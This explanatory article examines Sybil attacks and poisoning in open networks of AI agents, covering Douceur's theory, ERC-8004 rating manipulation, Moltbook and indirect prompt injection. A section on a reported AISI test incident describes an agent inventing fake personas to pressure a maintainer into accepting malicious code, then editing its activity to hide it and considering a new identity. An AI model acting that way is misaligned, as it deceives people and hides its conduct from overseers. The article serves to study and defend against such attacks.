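# Identity, Sybil attacks and poisoning in open networks of AI agents

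## What are Sybil attacks and poisoning, and why do open agent networks invite them?

In a Sybil attack, one party joins a computer network under many identities and passes them off as separate, independent members. Poisoning means supplying harmful material, such as false ratings, corrupted training data or booby-trapped tools, that others then learn from or act on. The standard account of Sybil attacks, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), is about peer-to-peer systems, in which the users' own computers store the files and do the work that a central server would otherwise do. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book that presented a psychiatric patient as having many personalities. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first poisoning attacks on machine learning to 2006, when they targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms.

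Both problems now affect AI agents. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts for someone over many steps and deals with other agents and services. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that sets an agent apart from a chatbot. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that controls it and on whose behalf it acts.

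Other members of a network never meet the principal and see only an identity, usually an account or a cryptographic key. In Douceur's simplest case, the identity is a short fingerprint of a public key. Whoever holds the matching private key can sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures. A laptop can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission, so one principal can hold as many identities as it likes. A Sybil identity is one of several that the same principal secretly controls and presents as independent members.

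An open, or permissionless, network lets anyone join with any number of identities, without approval. A permissioned network has a fixed list of members with one identifier each. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) describes three difficulties that distinguish open networks from permissioned ones: nobody knows in advance who will take part or how many participants there will be, participants come and go at any time, and each may use an unlimited number of identifiers. Only the third is the Sybil problem, and it can occur without the others. For example, a network might know every company that will ever use it and still be unable to tell how many of its accounts belong to each one.

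*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an open network of agents would work. A user wants someone to analyse a dataset, write a report and draw the figures. The user's agent broadcasts a short description of the job, and agents that judge it suitable offer to help. The parties then check one another's identities and past records, agree terms and start work. At nearly every step, the user's agent has to decide how far to trust an agent it doesn't know, and most of its evidence comes from other unfamiliar agents.

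### Four meanings of "identity"

Much of the confusion about agent identity comes from using "identity" to mean four different properties, any of which a network may lack.

Authenticity means that a message comes from the holder of the same key as before. Digital signatures provide it easily, but some agent systems don't use them. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) examines software pipelines that identify an agent only by its position in the workflow. When a tool call fails and the coordinating program retries it, any process that responds in that position is accepted as the original agent. In 45 recorded runs, nothing verified that a retry had reached the same endpoint. The paper classifies this as a Sybil attack, but it is closer to impersonation, because the attacker takes over a single identity belonging to another agent, whereas a Sybil attacker has many identities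 that are all authentically its own.

Distinctness means that two identities belong to different parties. Signatures cannot establish this, because one party can hold a thousand keys and produce valid signatures with all of them. Douceur observed that most earlier research on electronic identities had dealt with persistence and forgery, not distinctness, and he argued that large networks cannot in practice establish distinctness without a central authority.

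Accountability means that someone answers for what the identity does. An identity can be accountable without being distinct, and the reverse is also possible. A company may openly answer for 500 agents that are all its own, while an anonymous member may be provably different from all the others and still be impossible to sue. Reid and colleagues point out that no body on the open internet has the authority to issue identities to every agent, so an agent can break a deal and return under a new identifier.

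No credential can guarantee good conduct. A well-known firm with a verified key can still publish a carelessly made tool. The usual evidence for good conduct is a track record, which is useful only if its owner cannot abandon it and start again under a new identity. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises an older result by Friedman and Resnick that where pseudonyms are easy to get, members have to distrust every newcomer, which is wasteful because most newcomers may be honest. Friedman and Resnick describe a solution in which pseudonyms are free but their holders cannot replace them.

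### Where networks count members

Fake identities do harm only where a process depends on how many members there are or how many of them agree, and networks have many such processes. Reid and colleagues say that a Sybil attacker can saturate any process that takes the number of agents as a signal.

| Process | What the network counts | What many identities buy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Favourable reports from trading partners | A good name for the attacker's own agent, or a bad one for a rival |
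| Votes | Members for and against | A majority, or enough votes to block one |
| Replicated work | Matching answers from several workers | The same wrong answer several times over |
| Averaged model updates | Contributions to a jointly trained model | A stronger pull on the model |
| Search rankings | Downloads, links and endorsements | A place at the top of the list |

In Reid and colleagues' example for ratings, an attacker's identities A, B and C report good dealings with its identity D. An agent that looks up D finds several good reports and cannot tell that the attacker wrote them all. Replicated work fails in much the same way. Peer-to-peer systems store a file on several machines so that losing one does not matter, or split a secret among several so that none can read the whole. If one machine is posing as all of them, its failure destroys every copy of the file, and its operator can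 read the whole secret. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model by sending their updates to a server, which averages them.

An attacker who can create identities freely can quickly defeat a protocol that relies on counting members. Suppose 100 honest agents run a protocol that is safe as long as fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave in any way, including lying and colluding. If the attacker registers 49 fakes, they make up just under a third of the 149 members. A fiftieth brings them to exactly a third of 150, and the protocol is no longer guaranteed to be safe, even though only one dishonest party has joined. If the same agents decide by simple majority, 100 fakes tie the vote and 101 win it.

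Growth does not protect a network much. Doubling the number of honest agents doubles the number of fakes needed to break it, but that matters only if each fake costs something. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports median fees between 0.27 and 5.5 US cents for posting a single rating on three blockchains with agent registries, so fifty ratings would cost less than three dollars in fees. Douceur calculated that if each faulty party can pass as *g* members, a system that tolerates a share φ of faulty identities tolerates only a share φ/*g* of faulty parties.

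Fake identities can distort combined numbers as well as votes. Suppose 100 honest agents each quote a price of 10 dollars for a job and one attacker quotes a million. The average jumps to about 9,911 dollars, while the median, the middle value, stays at 10. Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can push the combined result arbitrarily far from the truth. A textbook chapter, *Robust estimators*, puts it at zero for the average, because one bad value is enough however many good ones there are, and at about one half for the median. The median is therefore much better against a fixed number of liars, but an attacker who can create identities for free can keep adding them until the median moves too. In this example, it stays at 10 dollars with 99 fake quotes of a million and rises to 500,005 with the hundredth.

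### Where the one-third bound comes from

The threshold of a third in the example goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which also gave Byzantine members their name. Generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". The loyal generals must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his order. Lamport and colleagues showed that without signatures this is possible only if *n* > 3*f*, where *n* is the number of generals and *f* is the number of traitors.

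The core of the argument involves only three generals: a commander and two lieutenants. The first lieutenant receives the order "attack", but the second tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander gave two different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which. If the commander is loyal, the first lieutenant must attack, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who received "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, so no protocol for three generals works when one of them is a traitor.

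For larger groups, suppose that some protocol let 3*m* generals cope with *m* traitors. Then three generals could run it among themselves, each playing the parts of *m* of the others. One traitor among the three would account for at most *m* traitors in the larger game, the protocol would cope, and the three would have done what the first argument ruled out. (The proof thus rests on one participant acting as many, which is the Sybil attacker's method as well.)

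With unforgeable signatures, the second lieutenant can no longer invent an order that the commander never signed. Lamport and colleagues found that loyal generals can then agree on what was ordered, however many traitors there are. But the group must still combine its members' reports, and the rules that Lamport and colleagues suggest for this, a majority vote or a median, both fail once the fakes match the honest members in number. The bound of a third also applies again, even with signatures, when messages may be delayed for an unknown length of time. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's survey of results gives it as the limit for that setting.

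This mathematics assumes that the generals know how many they are and that the receiver of a message knows which general sent it. For open networks, that assumption matters more than the mathematics itself. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden ask how a protocol that waits for agreement from more than two-thirds of the members could run when the number of members is unknown, or when one member can pose as many. Blockchains get round this by counting something other than members, such as computing power or locked-up money.

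### What agents change

Everything so far would also apply to file-sharing programs, but AI agents make convincing fake identities easier to create. Douceur opened his paper with a remark by Judith Donath, a researcher of online communities, that by some accounts one can have as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create. Time and energy used to limit the number of convincing fakes. A fake customer had to write reviews, answer questions and build up a plausible past, so people who wanted many of them hired workers. Reid and colleagues mention the teams of outsourced reviewers who push up product scores in online shops. An agent does this work itself. The same specification can run as any number of instances, each with its own memory and conversations, and the only added cost of another instance is running the model.

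Honest agents have a related weakness. Many of them run the same few models, so agents with unconnected principals may share blind spots and make the same mistake at the same time. Even if a network could prove that a hundred agents represented a hundred different parties, it would then have a good deal fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

Agents are also harder to protect from bad contributions than file-sharing programs are. A file-sharing program looks for an object with a known fingerprint and can discard anything that doesn't match. A good answer to "analyse this dataset" has no known fingerprint, so the agent has to read what it receives. A language model takes in both data and instructions as text, and it may treat a sentence inside a product description or a tool's output as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. NIST lists it separately from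 poisoning, which in its taxonomy means attacks during training. These are data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or alters training examples, and model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters, for instance by sending malicious updates in federated learning. Writers on agents use the word more loosely, with some reason, since it makes little difference to the victim whether the harmful text arrived in training data or in a message. In this wider sense, poisoning covers harmful data, model updates, ratings, tools and messages.

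Sybil attacks and poisoning make each other worse. An attacker with many identities can push the share of bad inputs past the breakdown point of whatever rule combines them. Fake users can also praise a poisoned tool until it tops the rankings, and when someone finds the poison, the attacker drops the identity responsible and continues with the rest. Poisoning, in turn, gives the attacker more agents, because an agent that obeys an injected instruction works for the attacker from then on. It still has a genuine key and a real principal, so no check for fake identities will catch it. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and Du on debates between agents, in which a minority under the attacker's control injected confident arguments and led the remaining agents to the conclusion the attacker wanted. The number of Byzantine members, which the classical theory caps in advance, can therefore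 grow while the protocol runs.

Defence is difficult because honest principals also run fleets of agents. A retailer might have 200 purchasing agents, each with its own key so that the retailer can track its spending and shut it down separately. If all 200 rate the same supplier after real purchases, the ratings are honest, but a rating system that counts them as 200 separate customers will produce a misleading result. Limiting each principal to one identity would prevent the miscount but also forbid the fleet. The network needs to know which identities share a principal when it counts them, but may not need to know at other times. Fleets also make attacks hard to measure. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. That is an average of about 88 agents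 per person, but it is impossible to tell from the ratio alone whether these are honest fleets or fake identities.

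## How common are fake identities in today's agent networks?

Nobody can count fake identities directly, because whoever controls them hides the connection between them. Researchers instead look for traces that a common controller tends to leave, such as wallets first funded by the same source, accounts that post within the same second, or thousands of profiles with identical text. Two open networks have produced enough public data for this: ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on public blockchains, and Moltbook, the social network for agents.

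### How ERC-8004 works

Marco De Rossi and three co-authors proposed ERC-8004 in 2025 for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. The standard defines separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. Each is a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and that anyone can call for a small fee.

The identity registry issues a numbered, transferable token to anyone who asks for one, so registration proves only that the registrant controls a key. The owner can attach a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it, but can also leave the link empty.

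Each rating in the reputation registry consists of the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet address, a value, two free-form labels and an optional link to a document with evidence. The contract rejects ratings from an agent's own owner or authorised operator and accepts them from everyone else, whether or not they have ever dealt with the agent. The registry has no official score, but a built-in function returns the plain average of the ratings from the reviewers the caller lists. The specification warns that an average over all reviewers is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and it leaves the choice of reviewers to outside services.

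The validation registry is meant to hold statements by third parties that have checked an agent's work, but it has hardly been used so far. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no copy in use on the three blockchains they studied. Yulin Liu's *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves the registry out because it held almost no data.

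### Registrations without agents

Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the protocol's launch to 13 May 2026. These are their main figures:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
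| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once the flagged ones are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Of the 173,473 registrations, only about 12,000 have both a valid registration file and a declared service. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations have no link to a file, as do 37% on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, 79% of agents have a valid file, but few of those files list a service. The paper's abstract calls the services "live", but the measurement covers any listed service, whether or not it responds, so the number of working agents may be even lower. Counting services in files that break the standard's format raises the shares with a declared service only to 3.5, 5.2 and 15.9%, so strict formatting rules don't explain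 the result.

An empty registration may be reserved for an agent that doesn't exist yet, so it isn't necessarily a fake identity. But few such agents appear later. When owners on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain added a missing link, they did so within a day of registering in more than 90% of cases. The files' text also suggests mass production. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 agents but only 14,530 different texts among them. One sentence, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", describes 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

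Ownership is also concentrated. The 50 largest recipients on each chain together received 48,260 tokens, 28% of the total. Some of these recipients are platforms that register agents for their customers. An address linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens and sent 6,909 of them on, each to a different address. Another platform, Olas, keeps 605 tokens, each linked to a separate service, in one shared contract. But 2,500 tokens on Ethereum and 3,200 on BNB Smart Chain went to two addresses that Xiong and colleagues could not connect with any project. A large holding may therefore belong to an honest operator with many agents, a platform or a Sybil attacker. Wide distribution doesn't prove that the owners are independent either, since the 6,909 addresses might belong to 6,909 customers or to far fewer.

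According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a separate study of ERC-8004 by Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found that there were many registrations but little activity, and that the better evidence was limited to a small group of agents.

### Reviewers with a common funder

A rating affects an agent's average immediately, whereas an idle registration misleads nobody until its owner uses it. To find reviewers under common control, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder. They could do this because a new wallet is empty and usually cannot pay its first fee until someone sends it coins, and the blockchain permanently records who did. They treated each group of wallets with the same first funder as a candidate Sybil campaign. They also followed chains of payments, so if A funded B and B funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group. The method works across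 blockchains too, because the same address can pay on several.

By this rule, most reviewers on all three chains are Sybils, and on Base nine out of ten. Without the flagged ratings, roughly 28,400 of the 34,461 rated agents would have no ratings at all. (The paper gives two slightly different results for this calculation. The table above follows its abstract and appendix, while its main text has 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4%.)

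A shared first funder doesn't prove that addresses are under common control. Many people get their first coins by withdrawing them from a cryptocurrency exchange, which may pay thousands of unconnected customers from one wallet. A platform may also cover its users' first fees, an employer may fund its staff, or someone may send a friend a few cents to get started. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, which removes some of these services but not businesses that pay from ordinary wallets. They don't discuss exchange wallets or estimate how often the rule groups strangers together. Their registration data include platforms that hand out tokens to large numbers of addresses, and a platform could hand out starting money too. The figure for Base therefore means that nine in ten reviewers share a funder, but the proportion under common control could be a good deal lower.

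The rule also misses some attackers, such as one who funds each wallet from a different source.

As a check, Xiong and colleagues examined how suspicious groups behaved, and described one group on each chain. On Ethereum, a single funder funded nine reviewers, who wrote 90 ratings of three agents. Each reviewer rated all three agents, on average more than three times each, and 89% of the ratings were a perfect 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in their busiest 24 hours. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100 in ten transactions, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions.

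Strangers who happen to use the same exchange would not behave like this. But the researchers selected these three examples, and a random sample of flagged reviewers would have tested the rule better. The 80 wallets on Base are also a poor test, because a contract funded them and the rule ignores contracts. They are good evidence that Sybil reviewers exist and that the rule can miss them. The case is strongest on BNB Smart Chain, where the 20 wallets, all from one source, account for about three-quarters of all ratings even if every other flagged reviewer is innocent.

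Common control doesn't prove an intention to deceive. The group on BNB Smart Chain gave a score of 70 in 73% of its ratings, and flagged ratings on that chain lowered the typical score by about ten points among agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers. Promotion therefore seems an unlikely motive, and an automated rating service that runs from 20 wallets would produce the same pattern. Promotion is more plausible on Ethereum, where the flagged ratings raised scores, most of all for agents with a valid file and a declared service, by a median of 15.9 points. The motive makes little difference to an agent that takes the ratings at face value, because 20 wallets with one owner still provide only one opinion.

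Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers had ever dealt with the agents they rated, a test that doesn't depend on who funded whom. At least 95% of ratings on each chain cite neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind used by x402, a protocol through which programs pay one another in digital dollars. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, so their ratings aren't necessarily false, but a reader can't verify them. Ratings that cite a payment are no more reliable, because the contract never checks the reference. On Base, 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without evidence.

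### How one rating can move an average

Under ERC-8004 an attacker may not even need many identities. The contract accepts any value up to 10³⁸ in either direction, and its summary function takes a plain average. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants the average to be *t*. The existing ratings add up to *nm*. After one more rating *v*, there are *n* + 1 ratings with a sum of *nm* + *v*, so the new average is (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *v* gives

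*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

For example, an agent with ten ratings that average 60 would need one more rating of 11 × 95 − 10 × 60 = 445 to reach an average of 95. The same formula gives the rating needed to lower a rival's average. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Honest ratings provide almost no protection, because the required value grows only in proportion to their number. Xiong and colleagues calculate that an agent would need around 10³⁷ ratings before the contract's limit on rating values prevented a shift of ten points.

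If the contract accepted only values from 0 to 100, one hostile rating could lower that agent's average from 99.9 to 99.8 at most. An attacker would need 1,549 ratings of zero to bring it down to 50, which would cost about four dollars in total at Base's median fee. All of them could come from one wallet, because the contract doesn't limit how often a reviewer may rate the same agent. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

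Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a score that others can trust while someone is trying to manipulate it:

- Commensurability: the ratings in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- Robustness: a minority of hostile ratings cannot move the score at will.
- Groundedness: each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Economic soundness: manipulating the score costs more than the manipulation can bring in.

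The plain average over all reviewers meets none of them. It fails even without an attacker, because users choose what to put in the value field. On Base, 730 entries above 100 are revenue figures. If an agent had ten ratings of 80 and one honest revenue entry of $1,640, its average score would be about 222. Callers can restrict the average to one label, but the labels have no fixed scale. Reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" both for marks out of 5 and for marks out of 100.

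To assess economic soundness, Xiong and colleagues compare the fee for a rating with the payments that agents receive. Among agents on Base to which they could trace payments, the median total received was $0.70, 259 times the median fee of $0.0027. This ratio overstates an attacker's profit, since a false rating would win at most some of an agent's future business, not everything it has ever earned. But the researchers had to leave out payments into shared wallets, so the true receipts may be higher. The sums are tiny either way, and the researchers did not investigate whether anyone had lost money through a manipulated score.

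### Counts since May

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 ERC-8004 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026, along with 527,270 ratings. Comparing this with the 173,473 registrations in May would be misleading, because Jin and colleagues cover more blockchains and the two studies must count differently. Their totals for Ethereum (29,172) and Base (40,591) are lower than those of Xiong and colleagues three months earlier. BNB Smart Chain probably did grow, since its August total of 238,206 is more than two and a half times the May figure, but it is hard to say by how much.

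The later data confirm that registering agents and rating them are largely separate activities. BNB Smart Chain has 62% of the identities but 2% of the ratings, while Base has 10.5% of the identities and 79% of the ratings. Jin and colleagues did not look for shared funders, so their study gives no newer estimate of how many reviewers are fake. It does show that little money is involved, with x402 payments on Base averaging 5.5 cents and totaling about $21,300 a day.

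### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum on which only AI agents were supposed to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security firm Wiz then discovered that the site had left its database open to anyone. The figure of about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents comes from that discovery. Nothing prevented one person from registering agents in a loop. Reporters at 404 Media also found that people could post under any agent's name, so Moltbook did not establish even authenticity.

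The average of 88 agents per owner may not describe a typical owner. If 16,999 owners had one agent each and the last had 1,483,001, the average would be the same. The 17,000 owners are also accounts, and one person may have opened several. Most of the 1.5 million agents did nothing that other members could see. Li's fourteen days of data contain posts and comments from 55,932 agents, less than 4% of the number the site claimed.

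Li tried to distinguish agents that acted by themselves from those prompted by a person. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, to check the site and decide whether to post. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, and a person's prompts will make those intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours give well over 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

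Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts the method requires. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. These percentages describe the site's busiest accounts, not all 1.5 million registrations.

Li's best evidence for the method comes from Moltbook's shutdown after the security breach. The site went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login token, so no agent could return until its owner reconnected it. If people were watching over the irregular accounts, those accounts should have come back first. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, against 36.9% overall. (That overall figure doesn't match the 54.8% that Li reports elsewhere.) The result suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, though it doesn't show that those owners dictated the posts.

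The shutdown can also distort the measure. If an agent posted exactly every four hours except during the shutdown, and its record had ten four-hour gaps and one of 44 hours, it would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced. The calculation is reliable only if it excludes the shutdown gap.

Li also checked the timing results against signs of promotional or made-to-order content, and against characteristics of the agent owners' Twitter accounts. Neither was related to timing. Li concludes that the three signals capture different kinds of human involvement. That may be right, but Li had expected them to agree, and the results could equally mean that one or more of the signals doesn't measure human involvement at all.

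The method has a more basic limit for measuring fake identities, because it looks at who starts a post, not how many owners are behind the agents. A thousand fake agents posting on a timer would all look autonomous. A single honest agent whose owner often gives it instructions would look human-influenced, and a script with random delays could pass for a person.

Li's evidence of coordination is more useful. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments and acted within fractions of a second of one another, which suggests a single operator. If so, the operator needed only four accounts because the site had no rate limits. After Moltbook intervened, the four accounts' share fell to 0.5%. The site had also made every agent log in again when it reopened on 3 February. A new login can shut out someone who has stolen an old token, but it cannot show whether two agents have the same owner.

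### When an agent creates the fake accounts

The fake identities described so far presumably had an owner who wanted them, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that an agent had created some without being told to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

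This was a small Sybil attack of a very old kind, in which invented colleagues vouch for a stranger's work. Unlike in the cases above, the agent's principal neither wanted the accounts nor knew about them. Anyone who holds principals responsible for their agents' identities will have to allow for this. Another agent in the same tests left public instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Several agents may therefore have been behind an account with an unbroken history.

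The incident can't be used to estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Ten of the 122 runs involved unsanctioned actions of some kind, nine of them among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent.

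It is also unclear whether the agent believed the people it was deceiving were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

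## Can fake identities be ruled out without a central authority?

ERC-8004 and Moltbook let anyone register any number of agents, so the fakes found there don't prove that a stricter network would fail too. Douceur makes a more general argument that no large network can establish that identities are distinct without a central authority. His argument combines four lemmas with a judgement that no large network can meet the conditions that would make the fakes allowed by the lemmas harmless. The lemmas are mathematical, so they apply to AI agents as much as to file-sharing programs, but the judgement depends on facts that need checking again for agents.

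### What a member can see of the others

In Douceur's model, every party has its own line to a shared communication cloud. Each party's messages reach all the others within a fixed time, though not always in the same order. Honest parties follow the protocol, and faulty ones can do anything their resources allow. Nobody can break standard cryptography.

Douceur's analysis follows one honest party, the "local entity", as it decides which identities to accept. Each honest party presents one identity, while a faulty party may present many. The local entity aims to accept all the honest identities and no others, but it sees only messages, not machines or cables. Douceur excluded direct links because a physical line to someone is already a kind of identification that a central body has supplied.

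In other respects the model favors defenders more than the internet does, since attackers cannot block or jam anyone's messages. This strengthens the result, because an attack that works under these conditions also works under conditions that are worse for defenders.

### Testing newcomers directly

Two identities can prove directly that they are different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. The local entity can therefore set each identity a task that uses up a scarce resource. It can test bandwidth by accepting only replies that arrive within a short interval, or ask each identity to store a large block of random data. It can also set a puzzle by sending a random number *y* and asking for two values, *x* and *z*, such that a hash of *x*, *y* and *z* joined together ends in a given number of zero bits. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks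 random, so the puzzle can be solved only by trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the average work, but checking an answer takes a single calculation.

The first lemma limits what such tests can achieve. A test must be easy enough for the weakest honest member to pass, so an attacker with 1,000 times that member's resources can pass it 1,000 times and present 1,000 identities. Making the puzzle 100 times harder would cut this to 10, but it would also exclude every honest member with less than 100 times the weakest member's resources.

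Under the second lemma, the limit of 1,000 holds only if the local entity tests all identities at the same time. Suppose it instead tests them as they arrive, with a puzzle that takes the weakest machine a minute. An attacker with one such machine can solve the puzzle, get an identity accepted and then use the machine for the next. It can add 1,440 identities a day, with no upper limit on the total.

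If a test measures computing speed or bandwidth, an attacker can reuse the same resource for another fake identity as soon as the test ends. Douceur saw no way to prevent this. With storage, the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the data and expel any identity that fails, so each fake permanently takes up space. But honest members must then give up most of their storage too, unless the test data is itself worth storing.

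### Relying on vouchers

A member of a large network cannot test everyone itself. It might instead accept any identity for which *q* already accepted identities vouch. The third lemma shows how colluding parties defeat this rule. If *q* is 10, ten colluders can each get one identity accepted honestly and then vouch together for an eleventh, a twelfth and as many more as they like. A single attacker with ten times the minimum resources can do the same, since by the first lemma it can get ten identities accepted by itself. (For a group of attackers, Douceur asks for combined resources of *q* plus the number of attackers. The extra covers rounding, because an attacker with 2.9 times the minimum gets only two identities.)

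For the fourth lemma, suppose that 1,000 honest members test newcomers, each at a time of its own choosing, and that *q* is again 10. An attacker with only the minimum resources divides the 1,000 testers into 100 groups of ten. It presents one identity to the first group, frees its machine, then presents a second identity to the next group, and so on. Each identity gets ten honest vouchers, so the local entity accepts all 100. In general, the number of identities an attacker can get accepted this way is the number of honest testers divided by *q*, rounded down.

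The rule requires only ten vouchers, so by the third lemma the hundred accepted fakes can admit any number of others. With 1,000 testers, *q* would have to be at least 32 to prevent this, because the attacker could then initially get only 31 fakes accepted, one too few to vouch for another.

Honest members can avoid the problem in the fourth lemma by all testing at once, but a newcomer then faces 1,000 puzzles at the same time. Douceur designed his puzzle so that one solution can answer them all. The newcomer joins the 1,000 challenge numbers into one text and searches for an ending that gives the whole text a suitable hash. Each tester finds its own number in the text and accepts the answer. If an attacker reuses a solution for two fakes, the tester receives the same text twice and can reject both. This solves the workload problem, but someone still has to get every member to test at the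 same moment.

Douceur's formula for the share of faulty parties that a network can survive, φ/*g*, is somewhat too strict, because it ignores that the fakes also increase the total number of identities. Suppose that a share *f* of the parties is faulty and each faulty party has *g* identities. The faulty share of identities is then *gf*/(*gf* + 1 − *f*). If the network tolerates a share φ of faulty identities, solving for *f* gives

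*f* = φ/(*g*(1 − φ) + φ).

For φ = 1/3 and *g* = 100, this is 1 in 201, because one attacker alongside 200 honest parties holds 100 of the 300 identities. The simpler formula gives 1 in 300.

### Ways round the result

The problems identified in the lemmas would be minor if all members had nearly equal resources, if everyone tested all identities at the same moment, and if the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur thought that no large network could meet these conditions, but he asserted this part of his argument without proof. A small network of similar machines might come close to meeting them.

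Another option is to rely on a central authority. Some systems use an explicit one that issues certificates, but Douceur warned that many depend on an authority without acknowledging it. CFS, a cooperative storage system, derived each machine's identifier partly from its internet address. This made fakes harder to create only because ICANN, which oversees address allocation, limits how many addresses are handed out. A network that identifies members by web domain or by keys built into their hardware likewise depends on domain registrars or the hardware maker. The danger is that the authority may change its rules for its own reasons. When Douceur was writing, engineers had proposed privacy extensions to IPv6, the newer address system, that would have removed much of the central allocation CFS needed. An agent network that gives one vote to each web domain or cloud account would be exposed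 to similar changes in prices or terms.

Zhang and colleagues note that central registries can become bottlenecks, and that their authority may not extend to other organisations' networks.

A third option is to let fakes in and limit the harm they do. Douceur mentions only briefly that some systems may tolerate a limited number of fakes per attacker, but much of the later work starts from this idea. Reid and colleagues suggest mapping which agents influence which others to reveal hidden concentrations of power, though they add that open networks do not yet have the infrastructure for it.

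Later researchers also dropped the assumption that members start out as strangers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes methods that start from a few trusted members and follow existing social ties, assuming that few ties lead from honest members to fakes. It also mentions "pseudonym parties", where people show up in person to prove that they are separate human beings. Both approaches use knowledge from outside the network, which Douceur's model excludes.

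### Counting work instead of members

Bitcoin has no membership authority, and anyone can join under any number of identities. It isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't establish which identities are distinct. Participants compete to solve hash puzzles, and whoever solves one may add the next block of transactions to the ledger. Honest participants follow the chain of blocks that contains the most work. Someone with 10% of the computing power therefore adds about 10% of the blocks, however many identities they use.

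The first lemma still holds, but its consequences are less serious. An attacker with 1,000 times the power of an ordinary machine counts as 1,000 machines. That is 9% of the total if there are 10,000 honest ordinary machines, which Bitcoin can tolerate, but half if there are only 1,000, in which case Bitcoin's guarantee fails. The attack from the second lemma fails because Bitcoin never accepts an identity permanently. Each block needs new work, which cannot be reused for another block.

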